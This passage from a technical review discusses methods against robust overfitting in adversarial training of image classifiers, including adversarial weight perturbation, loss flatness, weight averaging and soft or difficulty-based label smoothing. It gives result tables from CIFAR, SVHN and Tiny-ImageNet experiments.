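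The fix raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99% when training used the same seeds that had produced unstable networks, compared with 20.09% for regular runs. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5. Clean accuracy was 52.90%, half a point below the regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, a regulariser that trains the network to tolerate small changes to its weights, did not eliminate the masking.

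## Flattening the loss and averaging the weights

Some regularisers act on the network's weights rather than its outputs. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights shift slightly, and weight averaging replaces the final weights with a running average. Researchers usually explain both methods by the idea that a network generalises better when its loss is flat.

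### What a flat loss means

Let ρ(w) be the average loss on attacked training images for a network with weights w, and let v be a small change to those weights. The loss is flat around w if ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) stays small for every such v, and sharp if some v raises the loss a lot. Measuring flatness requires attacking the images again at every w + v, because an attack computed for the old weights is too weak against the new ones.

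Flatness might help because the loss on new images has a slightly different shape from the loss on training images. For example, a network with one weight might have a training loss of ½a(w − w₀)² and a test loss that is the same curve shifted sideways by s. Training ends at w₀, where the test loss is ½as². If the curvature a is 100 times as large, the same shift produces a test loss 100 times as large. This example only concerns the gap between training and test loss, so a network whose loss is very flat can still have a high loss on both.

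Naive measures of flatness are unreliable because rescaling a network's weights can change the result without changing the function it computes. Suppose a network computes w₂·max(0, w₁x) with both weights equal to 1. Raising w₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 10%. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but raising w₂ by 0.1 doubles the output. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, showed the same effect in a ResNet-18, where normalisation layers cancel any rescaling of the convolutional weights. Doubling those weights reduced the largest curvature of the clean loss from 1,990 to 505, and halving them instead raised it to 7,936, with no effect on robustness in either case.

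The usual solution is to limit the weight change in each layer l in proportion to the size of that layer's weights:

$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|.$$

Doubling a layer's weights then doubles the allowed change too, and the measured flatness stays the same.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) tracked the flatness of the loss while training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. The loss stayed flat up to the best checkpoint at epoch 103, then sharpened as the network overfitted. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. TRADES, MART and early stopping gave a flatter loss and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest test accuracy, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on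 its training images.

They therefore looked for a way to keep the loss flat while training continued. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\rho(w+v).$$

One update has four steps:

1. **Attack the images.** Run PGD against the current weights w, as in PGD-AT.
2. **Attack the weights.** Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights. Move each layer in its gradient direction by γ times the norm of its weights, which gives v.
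3. **Compute the training gradient.** Use the same attacked images, but take the gradient at w + v.
4. **Undo the change.** Apply that gradient as a normal training step and subtract v, so that the next update starts near w and not near w + v.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) moves each layer's weights by half a percent of their norm at the common setting γ = 0.005. A ten-step image attack and a weight update together take 11 gradient computations. AWP adds one more, which agrees with the measured overhead of about 8%. Using more steps in the weight attack made almost no difference.

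The direction of the weight change matters. Random changes had to be as large as the weights to flatten the loss as much as AWP did at γ = 0.005. Changes that large made the network hard to train and lowered its robust accuracy.

Wu, Xia and Wang also support AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee on the average test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The bound adds up the training error, a flatness term like the one AWP reduces, and a complexity term. In its usual form the complexity term is

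$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of training images and δ the chance that the bound fails. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.005‖w‖ on every weight, the KL divergence is 20,000. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images the term is then about 2.5, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is a reason to try AWP, but it guarantees nothing about a real network.

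### Results of AWP on PGD-AT and TRADES

With PreActResNet-18, AWP raised robust accuracy on every dataset that Wu, Xia and Wang tested. These are percentages averaged over five runs, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Dataset and norm | Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | PGD-AT | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 | 84.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | with AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 | 81.11 |
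| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | PGD-AT | 69.15 | 65.93 | 89.57 | 88.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | with AWP | 72.69 | 72.08 | 90.18 | 89.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | PGD-AT | 27.22 | 20.82 | 56.33 | 54.61 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | with AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 54.19 | 54.39 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | PGD-AT | 53.36 | 44.49 | 92.18 | 89.85 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | with AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 93.85 | 92.59 |

AWP removed nearly all of the late decline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and most of it on SVHN. It also improved the best checkpoint, which weight penalties, cutout and mixup did not do in the same experiments.

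AWP's effect on clean accuracy is harder to judge. It lowered clean accuracy by about 3.5 points at both checkpoints under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. However, the PGD-AT baseline's 85.57% at the best checkpoint is unusually high. Rice and colleagues, and Wang, Li and colleagues, both got just under 82% for early-stopped PGD-AT with the same architecture, about the same as AWP. AWP may therefore lose little clean accuracy compared with early stopping. AWP improved clean accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and on SVHN.

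The wider networks give a better test, because Wu, Xia and Wang attacked them with AutoAttack. RST in this table is TRADES with 500,000 extra images and a WideResNet-28-10, and the other rows use WideResNet-34-10:

| Method | Clean | Clean with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 |
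| RST | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 |

AWP helped TRADES twice as much as it helped PGD-AT, with no loss of clean accuracy. It helped RST least, probably because RST's extra images had already prevented most of the overfitting.

AWP still performs well. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, it was only 0.6 points less robust than ReBAT, which is three years newer.

### How closely flatness tracks robustness

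Wu, Xia and Wang judged flatness by looking at plots. Stutz and colleagues measured it in dozens of ResNet-18 networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with different regularisers and settings. They measured the rise in robust loss in two ways:

- **Average case.** Change every layer at random by up to half its norm, attack the test images again with 20-step PGD, and average the rise over ten random changes.
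- **Worst case.** Search for the weight change and the image changes together, within a much smaller limit. The paper gives this limit as 0.003 of each layer's norm in one place and 0.00075 in another.

The worst-case and average-case measures are both higher when the loss is sharper, so "sharpness" is the clearer name for them. Rescaling the network left the worst-case measure almost unchanged and changed the average-case measure only slightly.

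During PGD-AT, sharpness rose as soon as the network began to overfit. Across all the networks, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images. Worst-case sharpness, the kind that AWP reduces, had a correlation of only 0.54. Noise may partly explain the lower figure, since retraining the PGD-AT baseline changed its worst-case sharpness from 6.49 to 5.1. Flatness of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27.

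Some of the individual networks fit the pattern less well. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points, and the sharpness values are for the final checkpoint:

| Training method | Robust, final | Robust, early stopping | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.22 | 6.49 |
| Constant learning rate | 37.1 | 41.1 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
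| Weight averaging | 40.0 | 47.0 | 1.29 | 6.00 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Batch size 8 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 1.55 | 12.27 |
| TRADES | 43.3 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 2.26 |
| AWP | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |

A constant learning rate gave a much flatter loss than PGD-AT but no more robustness, while very small batches gave a sharper loss and more robustness. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, gave a flatter loss than AWP by both measures but was four points less robust. With early stopping, plain PGD-AT was within a point of AWP in robustness, so sharpness at the end of training mainly reflects how badly a network has overfitted.

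The strong correlation is also with robust loss, which can change a lot while robust accuracy barely changes. PGD-AT ended with a robust loss of 3.9, well above the 2.3 that comes from giving all ten classes equal probability. Lowering a loss that high mostly makes wrong answers less confident. Label smoothing, for example, cut the loss to 2.1 but improved robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The network's confidence may also account for part of the correlation. Scaling up the logits changes no prediction, but it increases the loss on confident mistakes and how much a weight change can raise that loss. Limiting each layer's weight change in proportion to the size of its weights doesn't correct for this.

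Stutz and colleagues also measured eight public networks from RobustBench, all trained with early stopping. They saw these as further support for the link between flatness and robustness, because the eight were generally flatter and more robust than their own networks. Among the eight, however, sharper networks tended to be more robust, with a correlation of about −0.5 between average-case sharpness and robust error. The sharpest network had a value of 0.70 and the highest robust accuracy, 59.2%, while the flattest had 0.08 and 54.2%. The networks differ in architecture and training data, which could hide a benefit of flatness, but sharpness clearly can't be used to rank well-trained networks by robustness.

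Even a perfect correlation would not show that a sharp loss causes overfitting. Overfitting might sharpen the loss as a side effect, or both might result from fitting the training images too closely. AWP deliberately flattens the loss, but it also makes the training images harder to fit. The final PGD-AT network had 89% robust accuracy on its training images, compared with 57% for AWP. Either effect, or both, could therefore explain AWP's success.

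### Perturbing the weights for selected images

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) varied the limit on the size of the weight change in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). A small change improved the best checkpoint, while a large one made it much worse. They then computed the weight change from only some of the images in each batch, chosen by their loss. Using only small-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, but using only large-loss images didn't prevent it and lowered robust accuracy.

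If tolerance to weight changes were useful in itself, the large-loss images should have helped too. Yu and colleagues conclude that AWP works by stopping the network from memorising images whose loss is already small. This agrees with their experiments on removing small-loss images from training, but it has the same weakness, since any limit on how closely the network fits its images might have worked.

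Robust weight perturbation (RWP) computes v only from images with a loss below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, so an image qualifies if the network gives its true class a probability above about 18%. Few images qualify early in training, so RWP barely perturbs the weights. Later, it takes up to ten steps to raise the loss on the qualifying images, stopping once none remain below the threshold. The training gradient still uses the whole batch. Ten extra steps nearly double the gradient computations in an update, so RWP can require much more computation than AWP late in training.

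With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, RWP did better than AWP on both accuracies. The C&W column gives robust accuracy under an attack on the margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit:

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.52 | 55.47 | 54.51 |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 85.67 | 58.57 | 55.78 |
| PGD-AT with RWP | 86.86 | 62.87 | 56.62 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 56.05 | 53.67 |
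| TRADES with AWP | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.92 |
| TRADES with RWP | 86.14 | 60.45 | 58.07 |

With PGD-AT, RWP's lead over AWP shrinks from 4.3 points under PGD to 0.8 under C&W, so most of it is specific to the PGD attack. The TRADES result is more convincing, as RWP leads by 2.2 points under C&W and 1.6 points in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RWP improves on AWP by only 0.3 points under PGD.

### Smoothing the loss in both inputs and weights

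Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, argue for concentrating on nearly the opposite images. They define an image's adversarial vulnerability as how much the attack raises its loss. Adversarial training minimises the total loss over all images, so some images can become more vulnerable if others improve by more, which they call the robust shortcut.

Vulnerability became more uneven across training images as a PreActResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10. At the most robust checkpoint, an attack within the perturbation budget could change the model's prediction on about 20% of training images. About half kept the same prediction at twice the budget, and 14% kept it however far the researchers moved the image in the attack's direction.

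One experiment tested whether uneven vulnerability across images causes overfitting by fine-tuning a trained network with a penalty on changes in the logits, applied only to the most vulnerable 10% of images. A stronger penalty made vulnerability more even and improved robust accuracy on test images, but it lowered clean accuracy. Penalising output changes on every image, as TRADES does, can also improve robustness, so the gain might not come from making vulnerability more even.

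Li and Spratling's full method, ISEAT, penalises changes in the logits under both an image attack and a weight attack, and does so more heavily for more vulnerable images. They report that it improves on earlier methods and that extra data or augmentation improves it further.

RWP and ISEAT are hard to reconcile. An image's loss after the attack is its clean loss plus its vulnerability, so every image below RWP's loss threshold of 1.7 also has a vulnerability below 1.7. RWP therefore regularises many images that Li and Spratling consider already over-regularised. Both methods could still work if limiting how closely the model fits its training images reduces overfitting, whichever images are affected.

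### Exponential and stochastic weight averaging

Weight averaging doesn't change the training updates at all. It keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and after each update moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

At test time the network uses θ′, an exponential moving average of the weights over training. Weights from k updates ago have a factor of (1 − τ)τᵏ in this average, so a higher decay rate τ gives older weights relatively more influence.

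For τ = 0.999, the weights in the average have a mean age of 999 updates. Half of the average comes from the last 693 updates and 95% from about the last 3,000. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates, so 95% of the average comes from the last eight epochs. With batches of 512, that 95% comes from about the last 31 epochs. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in the final recipe of *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* by defining the decay per 1,024 images, so that a batch of 512 used the square root of τ.

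Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) originally gave equal weight to every checkpoint it collected, usually one per epoch from some point late in training. If θ′ is already the mean of n checkpoints, the update is

$$\theta'\leftarrow\frac{n\,\theta'+\theta}{n+1}.$$

Papers on adversarial training often use the name SWA for the exponential version as well.

Averaging helps partly because each update uses only a batch of images, which makes the weights jump around a good solution, and these jumps largely cancel in the average. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that, in ordinary training, averaging can replace the last phase of learning-rate decay and greatly reduces memorisation of wrong labels. Replacing the decay could be especially useful in adversarial training, where overfitting usually starts when the learning rate drops. Averaging can make the weights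 less noisy while the learning rate is still high.

The averaged network also acts as an ensemble that takes little extra compute. If the checkpoints are close enough that the output changes almost linearly between them, its output is nearly the average of theirs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, point out that a real ensemble would need several compute-intensive training runs and would make it unclear whether to attack the individual networks or the ensemble. Attacks on the individual networks are too weak against the ensemble, while attacks on the ensemble train each network less effectively.

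Gowal and colleagues tested different decay rates with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, using early stopping and a test that combined AutoAttack with another strong attack:

| Decay rate τ | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| 0.975 | 86.34 | 50.65 |
| 0.99 | 83.41 | 51.37 |
| 0.995 | 84.41 | 52.10 |
| 0.9975 | 84.91 | 52.31 |
| 0.999 | 84.62 | 52.21 |

Short averages did not improve robustness, while the three longest improved it by 1.3 to 1.5 points. Clean accuracy showed no trend, and most differences were within the baseline's spread of 1.2 points. Averages can also be too long. With 500,000 extra images, a decay of 0.995 improved robust accuracy by 0.7 points, but the longer average given by a decay of 0.999 reduced it by 1.3 points.

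### Why averaging stops helping

Averaging helps only while the checkpoints in the average are good. Suppose overfitting starts at epoch 100, with τ = 0.999 and batches of 128. At epoch 105, about 14% of the average still comes from before the overfitting, and at epoch 110 only 2%. From then on, the method averages overfitted networks. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) similarly say in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that the average "forgets" older parameters.

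In the runs of Wang, Li and colleagues, weight averaging alone improved the best checkpoint but didn't prevent the late decline in robust accuracy. *MEAT* (2024) likewise found that the averaged network loses robust accuracy as fast as the ordinary one. In the runs of Gowal and colleagues, however, the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so early stopping was less likely to miss the best checkpoint.

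Weight averaging also helps only if the attack works throughout training. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that averaging didn't make single-step adversarial training more robust.

### Choosing between AWP and averaging

Averaging needs one more copy of the weights and almost no extra computation, while AWP adds about 8% to training time. Averaging also seems safer for clean accuracy. In the runs of Wang, Li and colleagues, it raised clean accuracy at the best checkpoint by 1.9 points. In the experiments of Wu, Xia and Wang, AWP's effect ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 2.4, and adding it to PGD-AT under ℓ∞ attacks lowered clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets.

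AWP and weight averaging each raised the robust accuracy of the best PGD-AT checkpoint on a wide network by roughly 1.4 points, in separate experiments. They differ mainly later in training, when AWP prevents most of the decline and averaging doesn't. AWP is therefore the better choice when training has to run to the end, for example because no images are available for choosing a checkpoint.

It is less clear whether the gains from AWP and weight averaging add up. Gowal and colleagues expected that adding AWP would improve their results further, but suspected that averaging might already have a similar effect. Stutz and colleagues' measurements suggest that the two methods work differently at the end of training, when average-case sharpness was 1.22 with neither method, 0.35 with AWP and 1.29 with averaging. At the best checkpoint, where both methods help, their effects might overlap much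 more. Settling this would require runs with neither method, each alone and both together, all using the same code. Averaging combines well with some other regularisers, including distillation and data augmentation.

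## Softening the training labels

Adversarial training gives an attacked image the same one-hot label as the original, with probability 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. A soft label gives some of the probability to other classes. It may describe an attacked image more accurately, and it limits how much the network can lower its loss by becoming more confident on its training images.

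### Label noise in attacked images

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that an attack can make the original label partly wrong. Suppose an attack adds cat-like patterns to a picture of a dog, so that the correct label is now 90% dog and 10% cat. If 100 such pictures were labelled at random with those probabilities, about ten would be labelled as cats. The training set labels all 100 as dogs, so by this reasoning about 10% of those labels are wrong.

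They proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here q is the average probability of the true class on the N clean images, L limits how steeply that probability changes, and σ_m and σ_M limit its curvature. For small budgets, the bound rises with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. If every clean image is unambiguous, q equals 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound gives no information.

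To test the idea, Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, then trained a WideResNet-28-5 on these fixed images in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted, but it did not on the unaltered images. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at a size of 80/255, chosen to give a comparable test error, so distorting the images was not enough to cause overfitting. In full adversarial training, overfitting also faded when they used a small budget or kept only images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently.

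Label noise could also explain why robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy keeps rising. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), adversarial error rose sharply when networks fitted randomly assigned labels, while clean error rose much more slowly.

However, nobody can observe the true label probabilities of an attacked image. Dong and colleagues approximate them with the outputs of an adversarially trained network, but a person would usually still call an attacked picture of a dog a dog. Croce and colleagues defend the standard perturbation budget for that reason. Label noise also can't be the only cause of robust overfitting, because *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) reports it in linear classifiers with noiseless data and perturbations that never change the true label.

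### Label smoothing and gradient attacks

Label smoothing is the simplest way to soften a label. With K classes and a smoothing factor s, the label becomes

$$\tilde y_k=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-s}{K-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For ten classes and s = 0.9, the true class gets 0.9 and each other class gets about 0.011. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities, which puts the true-class logit ln 81 ≈ 4.4 above the rest. If the network gives the true class 0.95, training lowers that probability, whereas training with a one-hot label would keep raising it.

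Smoothing can also make a network look more robust than it is. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability. If a ten-class network gives the correct class, "dog", a probability of 0.9 and "cat" nearly all of the rest, PGD pushes the image towards "cat". If smoothing has spread the remaining probability evenly, PGD pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes and may not get far towards any of them. AutoAttack avoids this by targeting one wrong class at a time and by including an attack that doesn't use gradients.

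In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on SVHN using label smoothing with s = 0.9. Smoothing raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 66.20% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 38.44% under A³, a stronger attack in the style of AutoAttack. They describe the result as similar to gradient masking. Uniform smoothing did little for actual robustness in their seven other comparisons at a budget of 8/255, where it changed robust accuracy under A³ by between −1.1 and +0.8 points.

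### Soft labels from teacher networks

Uniform smoothing treats a truck and a frog as equally likely alternatives to a car. Knowledge distillation uses the output of another network, the teacher, as the soft label, so similar classes can get more probability. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same architecture as the network being trained, or is an earlier version of it.

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a student model with two fixed teachers, one trained adversarially and the other on clean images. AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes three terms in the loss: the usual adversarial loss with the true label, a term that pulls the student's output towards the robust teacher's, and one that pulls it towards the standard teacher's. Chen and colleagues also averaged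 the student's weights.

They report that combining the teachers with weight averaging raises clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across datasets and training methods. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the teachers. In the figures that Wang and colleagues collected for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination was 0.6 points more accurate on clean images than weight averaging alone and about equally robust. On CIFAR-100, averaging alone was slightly better on both measures, with 57.26% clean and 25.83% robust accuracy against 57.17% and 25.66% for the combination. The figures come from different papers, but they suggest that averaging provides most of the benefit at the best checkpoint.

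Dong and colleagues used only a robust teacher and chose how far to trust it. Their label is

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)+(1-\lambda)\,y,$$

where z is the teacher's logits on the attacked image, y is the one-hot label and λ is the teacher's share. The temperature T flattens the teacher's output when it is above 1. They chose both numbers by minimising the teacher's loss on attacked validation images, which gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Suppose the teacher gives a dog picture 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for horse. The temperature changes these to 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15, and mixing in the one-hot label gives 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12.

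With a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these labels raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05% at the best checkpoint and from 41.42% to 48.80% at the last. Fixing T = 2 and λ = 0.5 instead of tuning them reduced final robust accuracy to 46.33%. The tuned labels also removed nearly all of the late decline in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

In 2026, Takahashi and colleagues again used two teachers, but gave each a different role. Their method builds on information bottleneck distillation. Information bottleneck methods learn an internal representation Z of an image X that keeps information about its label Y and discards the rest, by maximising I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z), where I is mutual information. These quantities are hard to compute for a deep network, so the distillation method approximates this objective using a robust teacher's soft labels and a penalty on differences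 between the teacher's and the student's features.

Takahashi and colleagues added a teacher trained only on clean images:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),t_{\mathrm{clean}}(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),t_{\mathrm{rob}}(x')\big)+\beta F.$$

The clean teacher labels clean images and the robust teacher labels attacked ones. F is the feature penalty. It uses only the robust teacher in the "double" version and both teachers in the "joint" version. With α = 0.9, clean images have a tenth of the weight in the label terms.

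On CIFAR-10, the original method with one robust teacher reached 83.25% clean and 51.81% AutoAttack accuracy. The joint version reached 84.02% and 51.89%, and the double version 84.08% and 51.69%. Adding the second teacher improved clean accuracy by about 0.8 points, while the changes in robust accuracy were within sampling error. All three students had about 11 million weights, compared with 46 million in the robust teacher. With smaller students, the two-teacher versions lost robust accuracy faster than the original.

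### Soft labels from the network's own past

Temporal ensembling avoids a separate teacher by keeping a running average of the network's predictions for every training image:

$$\bar p_i\leftarrow m\,\bar p_i+(1-m)\,p(x_i).$$

An extra loss term then pulls the network's current prediction towards the average. With m = 0.9 and one update per epoch, about half of the average comes from the last seven epochs. The average is vague at first, sharpens as the network learns, and changes slowly even when the network suddenly becomes more confident after the learning rate drops.

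The effect of temporal ensembling on clean accuracy varies. In Wang and colleagues' collection, it reached 82.04% clean and 50.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about as robust as weight averaging alone but 1.5 points less accurate on clean images. When Lee and colleagues added it to PGD-AT with a WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 1.0 point and clean accuracy fell by 1.4.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, average the weights instead of the predictions and use the averaged network as the teacher. Their method, ADR, mixes the teacher's output with the one-hot label as Dong and colleagues do, but changes T and λ during training. T starts high and then falls, so the teacher's output is almost uniform early on, when the teacher is still poorly trained. λ rises as the teacher improves.

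The teacher will sometimes favour a wrong class. ADR then reduces the teacher's share for that image:

$$\lambda_i=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda-(t_{\max}-t_y)\big),$$

where t_max is the teacher's highest class probability and t_y its probability for the true class. If the teacher gives a car 0.5 for truck and 0.3 for car, and λ = 0.7, its share falls to 0.5. The final label gives car 0.65 and truck 0.25. As long as λ is below 1, this rule always leaves the true class with the highest probability. ADR uses the soft label in both the attack and the weight update.

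Wu and colleagues tested ADR with a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, and all figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 48.81 | 43.19 | 82.52 | 83.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | with ADR | 50.38 | 47.18 | 82.41 | 85.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10 | 48.17 | 82.95 | 82.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | with ADR | 51.02 | 50.40 | 83.40 | 83.76 |
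| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 24.95 | 19.66 | 55.81 | 56.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | with ADR | 26.87 | 24.23 | 56.10 | 56.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71 | 23.78 | 56.37 | 56.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | with ADR | 26.42 | 25.15 | 56.54 | 54.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-AT | 18.06 | 15.86 | 45.87 | 49.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | with ADR | 19.46 | 18.83 | 48.19 | 47.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 17.35 | 16.40 | 48.49 | 47.62 |
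| Tiny-ImageNet | with ADR | 19.17 | 18.86 | 51.82 | 50.87 |

ADR improved robust accuracy in every comparison, by 0.9 to 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and by 1.4 to 4.6 points at the last. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, robust accuracy still fell by 3.2 points late in training, whereas Dong and colleagues' fixed, tuned teacher cut this decline to 0.25 points. One possible reason is that ADR's teacher is an average of the network in training, so it also overfits, but later.

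Wu and colleagues also question using standard teachers. They found that robust networks are much less confident than standard ones, even on clean images, so a standard teacher's confident outputs may be a poor target. Takahashi and colleagues' results show no harm from the clean teacher at the larger student sizes, but that teacher had little weight.

### Why hard images may cause the damage

Lee and colleagues argue that one-hot labels do the most harm on hard images. They measured an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassified the unattacked image during training.

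A linear classifier shows why an attack affects hard images more than easy ones. If all images have about the same norm, the loss gradient of a correctly classified image at distance d from the decision boundary has a size proportional to σ(−d), where σ is the logistic function. An attack that moves the image ε closer to the boundary changes this factor to σ(−(d − ε)). With ε = 1, the factor rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard image at d = 0.5, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy one at d = 4. Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between two images at distances d₁ and d₂ widens whenever ε is less than (d₁ + d₂)/2. In CIFAR-10 networks, a larger attack budget also increased the errors on the 10,000 hardest images and barely affected the 10,000 easiest.

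They then removed images from training:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Discarding the hardest fifth of the training set improved robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing more hard images made robust accuracy fall again.

Several experiments suggest that the network memorises these images. It reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest when they were in the training set and 0% when they were not. The 0% is partly due to selection, because Lee and colleagues had picked images that networks usually get wrong. The results of training on only the 10,000 hardest images are more convincing. Standard training on them gave 77.60% clean accuracy, nearly as much as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial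 training on them gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% from the easiest. The hard images therefore contain many features that help a network classify clean images, but almost none that remain useful under attack.

Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered final robust accuracy only from 46.07% to 45.67%, so the correct labels contributed almost nothing to robustness. Removing those images raised robust accuracy from 46.07% to 48.81%. That is still below the 51.80% in the first row of the table, so hard images probably explain only part of robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues also found that a network still overfits without its large-loss images.

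The theory that Lee and colleagues offer is weaker than the experiments. It assumes that normal images have one robust feature and many non-robust ones. Hard images have only the non-robust features and a "memorisation" feature, which acts like a robust feature on training images but not on new ones. With m normal and n hard images, adversarial training gives the robust and memorisation features weights of

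$$w_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\mathrm{mem}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},$$

and gives the non-robust features no weight. The theorems state that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy on both kinds of test image, while clean accuracy falls on normal images and rises on hard ones. But the proofs require a non-zero bias b in the classifier, without deriving one from training. The two classes are mirror images in this model, so b = 0 is the natural choice, and then n has no effect on any of these accuracies.

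### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

Removing hard images costs clean accuracy, and the right number to remove depends on the dataset and the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image and smooth the labels of harder ones more. They record each image's errors up to epoch 90, ten epochs before the learning rate drops, and rescale the totals to a difficulty dᵢ between 0 and 1. The smoothing factor is then

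$$s_i=1-(1-s_{\min})\,d_i.$$

With s_min = 0.5, the setting used for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label, an image of medium difficulty gets 0.75 for its true class, and the hardest gets 0.5. The average value for the true class is about 0.9 because most images are easy.

Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under A³, in percent. The removal row discards the hardest 10% of images:

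| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | CIFAR-100, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 87.19 / 51.80 | 85.66 / 54.08 | 62.88 / 27.36 | 60.78 / 28.05 |
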